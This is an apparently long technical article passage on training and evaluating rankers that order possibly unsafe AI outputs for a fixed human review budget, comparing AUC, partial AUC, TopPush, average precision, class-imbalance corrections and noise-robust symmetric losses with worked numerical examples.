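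| Reviews | Unsafe outputs found | Safe outputs reviewed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 617 | 1,383 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 824 | 9,176 | 8% |

Even with an AUC of 0.99, reviewers leave 383 unsafe outputs unread if they review 2,000 outputs, and 176 if they review 10,000. They find 207 more unsafe outputs in the additional 8,000 reviews, or about one for every 39 reviews.

Without the assumption about normal distributions, the same AUC is compatible with almost any result. An AUC of 0.99 means that 9.99 million of the 999 million unsafe-safe pairs are in the wrong order. One ranker could put 990 unsafe outputs at the top and the other 10 below all 999,000 safe ones. Another could put 9,990 safe outputs at the top, followed by all 1,000 unsafe ones. Both have an AUC of 0.99, but reviewing the top 2,000 outputs would find 990 unsafe ones with the first ranker and none with the second.

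An extremely high AUC does guarantee that reviewers find a minimum number of unsafe outputs. The guarantee follows from a count used in *SeedER* (2026), a paper on retrieving facts from knowledge graphs. Every safe output that reviewers read must score at least as high as every unsafe output they miss. If they read 2,000 outputs and find only 600 of the 1,000 unsafe ones, the 1,400 safe outputs they read and the 400 unsafe ones they missed form 560,000 misordered pairs. That is 0.056% of all pairs, so an AUC above 0.99944 is needed to guarantee that they find more than 600. *SeedER* uses the same count to show that a low enough pairwise logistic loss, which is RankNet's loss, limits how much coverage a ranker can lose at a fixed budget.

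### Two rankers whose curves cross

Suppose two rankers each sort outputs by a single signal. Ranker A uses matches with known harmful phrases. A match almost always means that an output is unsafe, but many unsafe outputs contain none of these phrases. Ranker B uses the general subject of the conversation, which is weaker evidence but applies to almost all unsafe outputs.

| | Found in first 2,000 | Found in first 50,000 | AUC |
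|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker A | 600 | 700 | 0.84 |
| Ranker B | 450 | 900 | 0.94 |

The AUCs are based on the assumption that unsafe outputs are evenly spread within each stretch of the queue. On that assumption, the two rankers find the same number of unsafe outputs after about 22,600 reviews. A company that chose by AUC would pick B and, with 2,000 reviews a day, would miss 150 more unsafe outputs daily than with the other ranker.

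Neither ranker has the ideal ordering. A ranker that estimated q from both signals would on average find at least 600 in the first 2,000 and at least 900 in the first 50,000. If the company can't build one, it has to decide which part of the queue to rank well. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* recommends comparing models by the number of true positives within the review capacity, instead of by AUC, when that capacity is known exactly at the time of choosing. A top-weighted loss applies the same idea during training.

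### Partial AUC

The ordinary pairwise loss for m unsafe outputs with scores u and n safe outputs with scores v is

(1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(vⱼ − uᵢ)

where i runs over the unsafe outputs, j runs over the safe ones, and ℓ is a pairwise penalty such as RankNet's.

Partial AUC covers only the part of the curve up to a false positive rate β. The corresponding loss keeps the k = βn safe outputs with the highest current scores and drops the rest:

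(1/mk) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(vⱼ − uᵢ), with j running over the top k safe outputs

Training alternates between finding the top k and adjusting the ranker, since each adjustment may change the top k. The five outputs in the previous section's list were ranked safe, unsafe, safe, safe, unsafe. If k is 1, only the safe output in first place counts. Both unsafe outputs rank below it, so the partial AUC is 0, although the full AUC is one third.

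In the worked example, with 2,000 reviews, an unsafe output with 1,000 safe outputs above it is certain to be read, because at most 999 other unsafe outputs can also be above it. An unsafe output with 2,000 safe ones above it is certain to go unread. Therefore, only comparisons with the safe outputs ranked 1,001 to 2,000 among the safe ones can affect whether reviewers see an unsafe output. Partial AUC can cover exactly that band, because its definition also allows a lower limit on the false positive rate, here about 0.1%. Most methods set this limit to zero, so they also optimize comparisons with the first 1,000 safe outputs, for which the queue has room anyway.

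Partial AUC leaves out safe outputs just outside its range and weights all comparisons inside it equally. It also uses small random batches even less efficiently than an ordinary pairwise loss does, because a range of 0.2% includes only about two of the safe outputs in a batch of 1,000.

### The p-norm push, the infinite push and TopPush

The p-norm push, which Rudin introduced in 2009, keeps all the safe outputs but gives more weight to those near the top. For each safe output, it adds up the penalties against all the unsafe ones and raises the sum to a power p:

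Σⱼ [Σᵢ ℓ(vⱼ − uᵢ)]ᵖ

With p = 1, this is the ordinary pairwise loss apart from a constant factor. In the five-output list, the first safe output ranks above both unsafe ones, and the other two safe outputs each rank above one of them. If each misordered pair counts as 1, the first safe output contributes 2 of the total loss of 4 when p is 1, but 16 of 18 when p is 4. A larger p puts more weight on errors at the top of the list, but no formula links p to a number of reviews, so a company has to find a suitable value by trial.

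The order of the two sums affects how much weight each unsafe output gets. In one version Yang gives, the loss adds up each unsafe output's penalties and then raises that sum to the power p. In the five-output list, the two unsafe outputs have one and three safe outputs above them. With p = 4 they contribute 1 and 81, so nearly all the weight goes to the unsafe output at the bottom, which may be the hardest to bring within the budget.

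As p grows, the safe output with the largest sum dominates Rudin's version. The infinite push keeps only that one:

maxⱼ (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(vⱼ − uᵢ)

*Sparse Support Vector Infinite Push* (Rakotomamonjy, 2012) uses a hinge for ℓ. The hinge and the maximum both have corners where the gradient is undefined, so ordinary gradient methods don't apply directly. The training algorithm instead alternates between several simpler problems.

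Li, Jin and Zhou (2014), in *Top Rank Optimization in Linear Time*, found a much cheaper form. Since ℓ never falls as v rises, the worst safe output is always the one with the highest score. Their method, TopPush, compares every unsafe output with that one alone:

(1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(maxⱼ vⱼ − uᵢ)

The value is the same, but the worked example now requires 1,000 comparisons instead of 999 million. TopPush's total training time grows in proportion to the number of outputs, while that of the earlier infinite push algorithm grows slightly faster than the number of pairs. On Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, Li and colleagues trained TopPush in 0.15 seconds. The infinite push took about half an hour and ranked equally well.

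Both losses ignore every safe output except the highest-scoring one. This makes sense if unsafe outputs outnumber reviews, because an ideal queue then contains no safe outputs. In the worked example, even an ideal queue contains 1,000 safe outputs, so ranking unsafe outputs above the highest-scoring safe one makes no difference to what reviewers find. The losses also depend heavily on one label, so an unsafe output mislabeled as safe can dominate training.

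Li and colleagues also prove that a high AUC does not ensure a good ranking at the very top. The share of unsafe outputs ranked below the highest safe one can be as large as n times the share of misordered pairs, where n is the number of safe outputs. With 999,000 safe outputs, a ranker could misorder one pair in a million and still place a safe output above almost all the unsafe ones.

### Average precision and coverage at the budget

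Average precision takes the place of each unsafe output in turn, calculates the precision of the queue down to that place, and averages the results:

(1/m) Σᵢ (number of unsafe outputs down to output i) / (place of output i)

In the five-output list, the unsafe outputs are in places 2 and 5. The precisions at those places are 1/2 and 2/5, so the average precision is 0.45. Engineers train on this measure by replacing both counts in each precision with smooth versions. The result is a ratio of two sums over the data, and estimating it from a small batch introduces a bias, as it does for ListNet.

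Average precision has no range to set, so it can be used without deciding on a budget, but it also can't be adjusted to one. Like NDCG, it favours the very top of the ranking, but less strongly. Moving the first unsafe output from second place to first raises the precision at its place from 50% to 100%. Moving another from place 2,100 to place 1,900, with 600 unsafe outputs above it and none in between, raises the precision there from 28.6% to 31.6%. The first move therefore counts about 17 times as much as the second, compared with about 300 times under NDCG.

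A loss can also target coverage at the budget directly. If c is the score of the output just below the cut-off, Yang proposes

(1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(c − uᵢ)

which penalises unsafe outputs for scoring below the cut-off. With two reviews in the five-output list, c is 1, the score in third place. Using RankNet's penalty and holding c fixed, the pull is 0.27 on the unsafe output in second place and 0.88 on the one in fifth. The difficulty is that c changes whenever the scores change. Yang finds it by solving a second, smaller optimisation problem during training. *Talos* (2026) pursues the same target for recommender systems, which usually display only the top few items.

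### Measured gains

Li and colleagues compared TopPush with logistic regression, a simple ranker trained with log loss. They tuned both for the share of positives ranked above the highest-ranked negative.

| Dataset | Positives / negatives | Above first negative: TopPush, logistic | Average precision: TopPush, logistic | AUC: TopPush, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 500 / 268 | 12%, 6% | 0.872, 0.881 | 0.780, 0.810 |
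| news20-forsale | 999 / 18,929 | 19%, 9% | 0.843, 0.803 | 0.969, 0.973 |
| nslkdd | 71,463 / 77,054 | 63%, 22% | 0.978, 0.981 | 0.969, 0.972 |
| real-sim | 22,238 / 50,071 | 19%, 10% | 0.986, 0.989 | 0.992, 0.995 |
| spambase | 1,813 / 2,788 | 13%, 7% | 0.922, 0.920 | 0.942, 0.952 |
| url | 792,145 / 1,603,985 | 47%, 36% | 0.986, 0.993 | 0.988, 0.992 |
| w8a | 1,933 / 62,767 | 23%, 11% | 0.710, 0.450 | 0.922, 0.591 |

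TopPush roughly doubled the share of positives ranked above the first negative on most datasets and nearly tripled it on nslkdd, a set of network intrusions. Logistic regression had the higher AUC on six of the seven datasets, all but w8a, and the higher average precision on four. On w8a, its results varied so widely between random splits that its averages probably include some failed runs. TopPush's gains concern only the part of the ranking before the first false positive, which is far shorter than 2,000 reviews. Positives are rarest in w8a, but even there they make up 3% of the data, 30 times the prevalence in the worked example.

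Training for average precision helped less. A support vector method designed for it scored 0.935 on spambase, against 0.920 for logistic regression and 0.931 for an ordinary pairwise method. On news20-forsale it scored 0.832, above logistic regression but below the pairwise method's 0.850.

Partial AUC has better recent evidence, but for much wider ranges of false positive rates. *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the loss so that the computation in each training step grows with the number of items in a batch instead of the number of pairs. In neural networks trained to pick out rare kinds of image, the method raised partial AUC for false positive rates up to 30% from 0.888 with log loss to 0.956 on vehicles, and from 0.832 to 0.850 on large animals. A competing partial-AUC method did better still on large animals. In the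 worked example, a false positive rate of 30% would mean reading almost 300,000 safe outputs a day.

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data*, studied false-positive rates up to 10%, using known positives and many unlabelled items. Across 16 settings, training for partial AUC changed the result by between −0.008 and +0.057 compared with training for full AUC. Both methods corrected for positives hidden among the unlabelled items. A partial-AUC method that instead treated all unlabelled items as negative did worse than full-AUC training in every setting.

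A loss can instead be designed to miss no positives. Bougaham and Frénay (2025), in *Towards a Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Critical Applications*, trained classifiers on all the positives and only those negatives that could outrank some of them. Averaged over six datasets, coverage was 92.5% and the false positive rate was 20.4%. These were 4.3 and 12.2 points higher, respectively, than with other methods. With the same increases, the company in the worked example would find 43 more unsafe outputs a day but have to read about 122,000 more safe ones. That trade-off may suit a factory inspecting a few hundred circuit boards, but the company has far too few reviewers for it.

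### Safety monitors and low false positive rates

Some recent work on AI safety monitors aims for low false positive rates by setting a threshold after training, without changing the loss. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 20,000 examples, half safe and half unsafe, to predict a safety label. It then used only 51 safe cases to choose thresholds intended to give false positive rates of 1% and 5%. Each case accounted for about 2 percentage points of the measured rate, so the actual rates could differ from the targets. Even if none of the 51 crossed a threshold, the true rate could be as high as 5.7% at 95% confidence. In the worked example, even a 1% rate would send 9,990 safe outputs to review, five times the whole budget.

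*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a more careful procedure, which turns any safety score into an alarm rule with a statistical guarantee on either false alarms or missed detections. But both procedures only move a threshold, which leaves the order of the outputs unchanged. If people review a fixed number of outputs from a ranked queue, neither procedure changes which ones they read, but a different training loss could.

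### When the budget may change

A top-weighted loss is easiest to justify when the ranker is simple and the number of outputs reviewed is stable. If the ranker has to make errors somewhere, they do less harm among the 900,000 least suspicious outputs than near the cut-off. A moderate change in staffing doesn't undo the benefit, since a ranker trained for 2,000 reviews is likely to suit 2,500 as well. Newer algorithms have also removed much of the extra computation that a top-weighted loss used to require.

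If a larger change is needed, such as reading 50,000 outputs in a day after an incident, a ranker like A finds 200 fewer unsafe outputs than B because it was not trained to order the lower part of the queue. Traffic also matters, because the range for partial AUC is set as a share of the safe outputs. If traffic doubles and the company still reviews 2,000 outputs, the relevant share halves from 0.2% to 0.1%.

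A narrow range also uses less of the data. In the error bound that Jiang and colleagues prove, the term for safe examples is proportional to 1/(βn). With β at 0.2%, a million outputs protect against overfitting about as well as 2,000 safe examples would with the full range. Setting β at 1% raises the equivalent number to almost 10,000 and covers every budget up to about 10,000 reviews. A company that is unsure of its budget should therefore set the range by the largest number of reviews it might carry out.

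Weighted log loss is the safer starting point, because it targets the ordering that suits every budget and keeps the scores on a known scale. The company can then train a second ranker with partial AUC and compare the two rankers' coverage on held-out outputs at 200, 2,000 and 10,000 reviews. Detecting a difference requires many labelled unsafe outputs. If coverage is about 60%, its standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 unsafe outputs in the test set and 1.5 points with 1,000. If each ranker has better coverage at some budgets, the company can keep both and use whichever suits the day's budget, but it must then score every output twice. Unlike reweighting the same errors, better information about each output or more labelled examples can improve the queue at every depth.

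## Training on rare and unreliable labels

Even if people labelled every output in the worked example for a day, the ranker would have only 1,000 unsafe outputs to learn from. Some labels would also be wrong, although the example has so far assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. Rare labels and wrong labels need different remedies, and some remedies for rarity make wrong labels more harmful. (Outputs that have no label because nobody looked at them are a separate problem.)

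### How safe outputs dominate log loss

At the start of training, a ranker typically gives every output a score near 0, which under log loss corresponds to a 50% chance of being unsafe. The gradient of the loss then pushes each unsafe output's score up by 0.5 and each safe output's score down by 0.5. With 1,000 unsafe and 999,000 safe outputs, the upward pushes total 500 and the downward pushes total 499,500, so training begins by lowering all the scores. The two totals balance once the ranker gives every output a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. By then the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.0079, but the order of the review queue hasn't improved.

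Safe outputs can still account for most of the training loss after that. Suppose a partly trained ranker gives 900,000 safe outputs a 0.1% probability of being unsafe and 100 unsafe outputs a 1% probability. The safe outputs contribute about 900 to the total loss and the unsafe ones about 460. Lowering the scores of the safe outputs further wouldn't help reviewers, who will never reach them, but raising the scores of the 100 unsafe ones might.

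### Reweighting, resampling and focal loss

If one output in 1,000 is unsafe, reweighting multiplies the loss on each unsafe output by 999 so that the two classes count equally. The weights affect the order of the outputs only if the ranker can't learn the true probabilities. They make training less steady because a random batch of 1,000 outputs contains about one unsafe output, which would carry half of the batch's total weight.

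Resampling changes the data instead of the loss. Undersampling discards safe outputs at random, and oversampling repeats unsafe ones. SMOTE creates artificial unsafe examples that lie between a real one and its nearest unsafe neighbours. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested all three with logistic regression. In simulations where positives made up 30%, 10% or 1% of the data, the median AUC without resampling was never lower than with it. Undersampling often reduced the AUC, and reduced it more when positives were rarer. On data from 3,369 women with tumours in or near the ovaries, the AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 with every method.

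Their simulated models had at most 24 predictors, so the result may not carry over to large neural networks. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites a study in which resampling appeared to improve some machine-learning models' rankings, though their predicted probabilities were often poor.

Undersampling can leave a ranker with too few examples of the safe outputs it tends to flag by mistake. In the worked example, the ranker sends 1,400 of the 999,000 safe outputs to review. If the company kept only 1,000 safe outputs at random, to match the number of unsafe ones, the training data would include just one or two of those 1,400. The ranker would be trained on plenty of recipes and holiday plans but almost no harmless outputs that resemble harmful ones. Keeping 100,000 safe outputs would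 retain about 140 of the 1,400.

Focal loss, which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, reduces the weight of easy examples. It multiplies the log loss on each output by

(1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability that the ranker gives to the output's label. With γ = 2, a safe output rated at 0.1% keeps only a millionth of its loss. The 900,000 safe outputs above would then contribute 0.0009 in total instead of 900, while the 100 unsafe outputs would still contribute about 450.

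Focal loss reduces the weight of easy examples, which is useful if the labels are correct. But an unsafe output that someone has labelled safe also looks like a hard example, because a good ranker gives it a high score. Focal loss leaves these mistakes with most of their weight, while removing nearly all the weight from the easy examples that would otherwise outweigh them.

### Correcting the probabilities

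These remedies distort the predicted probabilities. In the tumour data, predictions without resampling were about right on average, but all three kinds of resampling led to strong overestimates. The distortion doesn't change the order of a queue, but it matters if the company also uses the scores to decide how many reviewers it needs.

If the company undersamples by keeping only a share r of the safe outputs, the odds of unsafe to safe in the training data are 1/r times the real odds. Multiplying the predicted odds by r, or equivalently adding log r to each score, corrects for this. With one safe output kept in 999, a prediction of 50% corresponds to a real probability of 0.1%, and a prediction of 99% corresponds to 9%. The ranker would have to predict 99.77% for an output with a real probability of 30%.

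With methods such as SMOTE, it is safer to estimate the correction. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues describe doing this by refitting only the constant that the model adds to every score, using the original data. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a study of stroke patients, a logistic model trained with SMOTE had a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.180. Recalibration, which here also adjusted the spread of the scores, reduced it to 0.123. The same kind of model trained without SMOTE scored 0.122 without recalibration.

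No single constant can correct the probabilities predicted by a ranker trained with focal loss, because the distortion varies with the true probability. With γ = 2, the loss is lowest when the ranker predicts about 7% for an output with a true probability of 0.1%, and 50% for an output with a true probability of 50%. These loss-minimizing predictions still rise with the true probability, so they keep outputs in the same order, and a flexible method such as isotonic regression can recover the true probabilities.

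### Prevalence and pairwise losses

Pairwise losses don't need a correction for the proportion of unsafe outputs in the training data. In *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021) average the pairwise loss over pairs of one unsafe and one safe output. Doubling the number of safe outputs doesn't change the expected loss, provided that the new ones come from the same distribution as the old. A ranker trained on data with 10% unsafe outputs therefore minimizes the same expected loss as one trained on data with 0.1%.

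The number of unsafe examples still limits how accurately the ranker can learn. The 999 million pairs in the worked example contain only 1,000 unsafe outputs, each repeated in 999,000 pairs. If only five outputs show a certain kind of misuse, pairing them with more safe outputs doesn't show what a sixth might look like. The number of unsafe examples also limits how precisely the ranker's AUC can be measured. For a ranker with an AUC of 0.99 and normally distributed scores, the standard error of the measured AUC is about 0.001 with 1,000 unsafe outputs and 0.003 with 100, even with unlimited safe outputs.

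A batch with no unsafe outputs contains no unsafe-safe pairs to train on. Engineers can avoid such batches by drawing the two classes separately, with perhaps 50 unsafe and 950 safe outputs in each batch. The pairwise loss stays correct on average because it averages over each class separately. But one pass through the safe outputs then uses each of the 1,000 unsafe outputs about 53 times, and a large neural network may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common.

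### The dispute over AUC and precision–recall curves

Researchers disagree about whether AUC is a good measure when positives are rare. The main alternative is the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against coverage. This area is roughly equal to average precision.

*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives the usual objection to AUC, that it relies on the false positive rate and so doesn't reflect how many errors people will face. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared methods for predicting missing connections in networks. Ranking the methods by AUC and by precision–recall area gave less similar results when the test data had ten negatives per positive than when the classes were equal in size. The paper recommends the precision–recall area, or precision at a cut-off, on imbalanced data, but the difference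 in rankings alone doesn't show which measure is right.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) defend AUC in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated three classifiers on data with positive-to-negative ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. Each classifier's AUC stayed the same on average, while its precision–recall area changed drastically. In one simulation, the same coverage and false positive rate gave a precision of 87% at 1:9 and 39% at 1:99. A company hiring reviewers needs to know about such a fall, but the fall doesn't mean the ranker has become worse.

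*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang et al., 2024) shows that the choice between AUC and the area under the precision–recall curve should depend on which errors matter, not on how rare the positives are. Swapping a safe output with the unsafe one ranked just below it improves AUC by the same amount anywhere in the queue, but improves the precision–recall area more near the top.

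Neither average precision nor AUC fits a fixed review budget. In the worked example, suppose the eighth unsafe output moves from place 10 to 9, or the 601st from place 2,001 to 2,000. The first move raises average precision about 600 times as much as the second, and both raise AUC equally. But with a budget of 2,000 outputs, only the second move brings another unsafe output to a reviewer. Richardson and colleagues suggest partial AUC for applications that depend on the top of the ranking, but they calculate it up to a false positive rate of 10%, which here would mean reviewing 99,900 safe outputs. If the company knows its budget, it can count the unsafe outputs ranked within it.

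The precision–recall area can also favour one group over another. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, and repeatedly chose small changes to the ranking that raised the overall area. The ranking improved for the group with more positives, and in one version of the experiment it worsened for the other. When they chose changes by AUC instead, the ranking improved for both groups. On real data, the results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence, and the bias was clearer when prevalence differed widely. If unsafe outputs are rarer in Thai than in English, a company that selects rankers by precision–recall area may therefore neglect Thai.

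### Wrong labels and AUC

Suppose that a fraction a of the outputs with "unsafe" labels are really safe, and a fraction b of those with "safe" labels are really unsafe. Assume also that the mistakes are random within each class, so a mislabelled safe output is no more suspicious than any other safe output. The AUC measured with these labels is the probability that a random output labelled "unsafe" scores above a random one labelled "safe". There are four possibilities:

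| "Unsafe" output is really | "Safe" output is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | safe | (1 − a)(1 − b) | AUC |
| unsafe | unsafe | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| safe | safe | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| safe | unsafe | ab | 1 − AUC |

Two outputs of the same class are equally likely to come in either order, which explains the halves. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

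noisy AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2

If a + b is below 1, the noisy AUC rises whenever the true AUC does. The better of two rankers therefore still has the higher noisy AUC, apart from sampling error, and we can compare them without knowing a or b. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama prove a more general version for training losses in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) and credit the original result to Menon and colleagues (2015).

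When harms are rare, a can be large even if labellers wrongly flag few safe outputs. Suppose 1,000 of a million outputs are unsafe, and labellers miss 10% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 1% of the safe ones. They correctly label 900 outputs as unsafe, but also put that label on 9,990 safe ones. Then a, the share of outputs labelled unsafe that are actually safe, is 92%, while b, the share of outputs labelled safe that are actually unsafe, is only 0.01%. The rankers stay in the same order, but the differences between their AUCs shrink by a factor of 12. Rankers with true AUCs of 0.99 and 0.95 would have noisy AUCs of about 0.540 and 0.537, and chance alone could move each figure by about 0.003.

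The number of "unsafe" labels within the review budget is a much more sensitive measure here. Let e be the share of unsafe outputs that labellers miss and f the share of safe outputs that they flag. If reviewers read K outputs, of which TP are really unsafe, the expected number of "unsafe" labels is

(1 − e)TP + f(K − TP) = (1 − e − f)TP + fK

If 10% of unsafe outputs are labeled "safe" (e = 10%) and 1% of safe outputs are labeled "unsafe" (f = 1%), the count of "unsafe" labels in the top 2,000 keeps 89% of the difference between two rankers. A ranker that puts 600 unsafe outputs in the top 2,000 would have about 554 "unsafe" labels there, and one that puts 540 there would have about 501. The count works better because the top 2,000 contain only about 14 of the 9,990 false alarms.

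Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, proves a similar result for discounted cumulative gain cut off at any rank. In Haddad's simulations, average precision kept almost the same order.

### Symmetric losses

Training needs a smooth loss instead of AUC, and most smooth losses lack AUC's protection against wrong labels. Suppose someone mislabels one of two safe outputs as unsafe. The mistake is equally likely to fall on either output, so if their scores differ by z, the expected value of the loss ℓ is (ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z))/2. If that value is the same for every z, the loss is called symmetric, and the wrong label has no effect on average.

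RankNet's loss isn't symmetric, because its values at a score gap of z and at −z don't add up to a constant. The sum is 1.39 when the scores are equal and 5.01 when they differ by 5, so wrong labels encourage the ranker to keep scores close together. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)), is symmetric because its sum is always 1. The hinge loss isn't symmetric, because its sum is constant only for gaps between −1 and 1. Both papers by Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama classify the hinge loss correctly, but Haddad lists it as symmetric.

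Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained small neural networks on 500 examples labelled positive, 35% of them wrongly, and 500 labelled negative, 45% of them wrongly. They measured AUC on correctly labelled test data. The unhinged loss in the table is 1 − z, which is also symmetric.

| Dataset | Sigmoid | Unhinged | RankNet's loss | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spambase | 0.860 | 0.909 | 0.792 | 0.777 |
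| waveform | 0.909 | 0.917 | 0.823 | 0.798 |
| twonorm | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.839 |
| mushroom | 0.978 | 0.972 | 0.890 | 0.822 |

The symmetric losses did better on all four datasets when some labels were wrong, but the losses did not differ significantly when the labels were correct. The savage loss, which limits the penalty for any one mistake but isn't symmetric, scored only 0.801 on spambase, so a limit on the penalty is not enough to explain the advantage. The unhinged loss did less well with deeper networks, possibly because it can fall without limit as the scores grow.

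These experiments used far more noise than a careful labelling team should produce, and equal numbers of positive and negative labels. Haddad tested linear rankers with between 0% and 49% of labels flipped. A symmetric version of RankNet's loss tended to do best at high noise levels, but the ordinary losses were competitive at low ones. One reason is that a flexible ranker with enough data doesn't need a symmetric loss. Suppose a fraction e of unsafe outputs are labelled safe, and a fraction f of safe outputs are labelled unsafe. An output whose true probability of being unsafe is q is then labelled unsafe with probability f + (1 − e − f)q. This probability rises with q as long as e + f is below 1, so log loss still leads to the ideal order.

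Symmetric losses also have drawbacks. The sigmoid loss barely pulls on a pair that the ranker gets badly wrong. In the earlier list of five outputs, B was the unsafe output in second place, and E was the unsafe output at the bottom, which reviewers never reached. Every loss compared there pulled harder on E than on B, but the sigmoid loss pulls with a strength of only 0.32 on E and 0.50 on B. The weaker pull on E helps if E's label is wrong, but is harmful if E really is unsafe and the ranker has placed it too low.

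A pointwise symmetric loss is a particularly poor choice for rare harms. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that it is lowest when the score depends only on whether the probability of a positive label is above or below 50%. Nearly every output in a review queue is below that level, so minimizing the loss need not rank an output at 40% above one at 1%. A pairwise sigmoid loss avoids this problem because minimizing it gives the ideal order. With either loss, the company cannot recover probabilities directly from the scores.

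### When reviewers miss the subtle cases

All of these guarantees depend on mistakes being random within each class, which is unlikely in practice. A reviewer will easily recognise a threat in plain words but may miss a dangerous error in a long technical answer, especially when unsafe outputs are rare.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 unsafe outputs are blatant and 200 are subtle. Ranker X is better at finding the blatant ones, and ranker Y the subtle ones. The table gives the probability that each ranker puts an unsafe output above a random safe one.

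| | Blatant | Subtle | True AUC | AUC with reviewers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker X | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.912 | 0.971 |
| Ranker Y | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.930 | 0.945 |

If reviewers label every blatant output correctly but mark 160 of the 200 subtle ones as safe, X appears better than Y, although Y is better. Here a is 0% and b is 0.016%, so the formula would have predicted almost no change. A low overall error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the labels will identify the better ranker.

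Labelling errors affect training in the same way. Suppose one output has a 30% chance of being unsafe, but reviewers recognise only half of the unsafe outputs like it. Another has a 20% chance, and reviewers recognise all of the unsafe outputs like it. The first has a 15% chance of being labelled unsafe and the second has a 20% chance, so even a ranker trained perfectly on these labels would put them in the wrong order. More data with the same errors would only reinforce that order, and a symmetric loss wouldn't correct it.

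Haddad notes that there is no guarantee if the error rate varies freely between queries, even when mistakes within each query are random. The equivalent in a review queue would be labelling teams whose error rates differ by language or policy.

*Learning with Confident Examples* (2017) proposes Rank Pruning, which estimates how many labels are wrong in each class and trains on the examples whose labels are most likely to be correct. The paper reports that in many cases the method nearly matched training on correct labels, even when half of the truly positive examples were labelled negative and half of the examples labelled positive were truly negative. But when an output labelled "unsafe" gets a low score, the labeller may have made a mistake, or the output may be one of the subtle harms that the ranker most needs to learn. Because unsafe examples are so rare, asking another person to check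 the label makes more sense than discarding it.

### How often people disagree

A company can't observe its labellers' mistakes directly, but it can have two people label the same outputs and compare their labels. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the people it had trained to compare answers for its InstructGPT models agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They were judging which answer was better, rather than whether an answer was unsafe.

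For rare harms, the overall rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two people independently label the million outputs, each missing 10% of the unsafe ones and flagging 1% of the safe ones. They agree on 98% of all outputs, but when the first person labels an output unsafe, the second agrees only 8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.07.

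Requiring both people to say "unsafe" removes most of the false alarms, leaving 810 correct "unsafe" labels and about 100 wrong ones, so a falls from 92% to 11%. The second person needs to check only the 10,890 outputs that the first one flagged. But the share of unsafe outputs labeled "safe" rises from 10% to 19%. This is usually worthwhile when comparing rankers by AUC, since the noisy labels now preserve 89% of the difference in AUC between them instead of 8%.

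The calculation assumes that the two people make independent mistakes. If both miss the same subtle harmful outputs, their labels agree, so looking for disagreements can reveal many of the false alarms but not those harmful outputs.

### Wrong labels at the top of the queue

*Neural ranking models for document retrieval* (2021) argues that pairwise losses are more sensitive to wrong labels than pointwise ones, because a single wrong label affects many pairs. The number of pairs matters less than their share of the loss. One false "unsafe" label among 1,000 real ones affects about a thousandth of the pairwise loss, and would have the same share of the weight in a log loss that counted both classes equally. Top-weighted losses are more vulnerable to wrong labels because they can give a single "safe" label a very large share.

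Suppose A, the output at the top of the list of five, is labeled safe but is really unsafe. Any loss will then wrongly push it down. The table shows A's share of the total downward push.

| Loss | Share of downward push on A |
|---|---|
| Pairwise sigmoid | 26% |
| Log loss | 44% |
| RankNet | 46% |
| LambdaRank | 82% |
| ListNet | 84% |
| TopPush | 100% |

A high share helps if A's label is correct, but if the label is wrong, training lowers the ranker's scores for outputs that resemble a real danger.

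Unsafe outputs mislabelled as safe also tend to be near the top of the queue, because a good ranker scores them highly. Suppose labellers miss 10% of unsafe outputs at random and never label a safe output unsafe. Suppose also that, as in the first example of ranker A, 120 of the top 200 outputs and 600 of the top 2,000 are unsafe.

| Part of the queue | "Safe" labels | Of these, really unsafe | Share wrong |
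|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | 92 | 12 | 13% |
| First 2,000 | 1,460 | 60 | 4% |
| Whole queue | 999,100 | 100 | 0.01% |

The problem gets worse as the ranker improves. A perfect ranker would place all 100 mislabelled outputs above every truly safe one, and TopPush would then compare every output labelled "unsafe" with one of those mislabelled outputs.

Adam, Mácha and colleagues (2020), in *General Framework for Binary Classification on Top Samples*, show that a single example can make training fail. They placed many negatives on the left of a square and equally many positives on the right, then added one negative far to the right of all the positives. A linear ranker whose scores rise from left to right separates all the other points perfectly, but its TopPush loss is 2.5, compared with 1 for a ranker that gives every point the same score. The researchers started training from 12 different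 positions, and it ended with the second, useless ranker every time. An unsafe output labeled "safe" could have the same effect as the stray negative.

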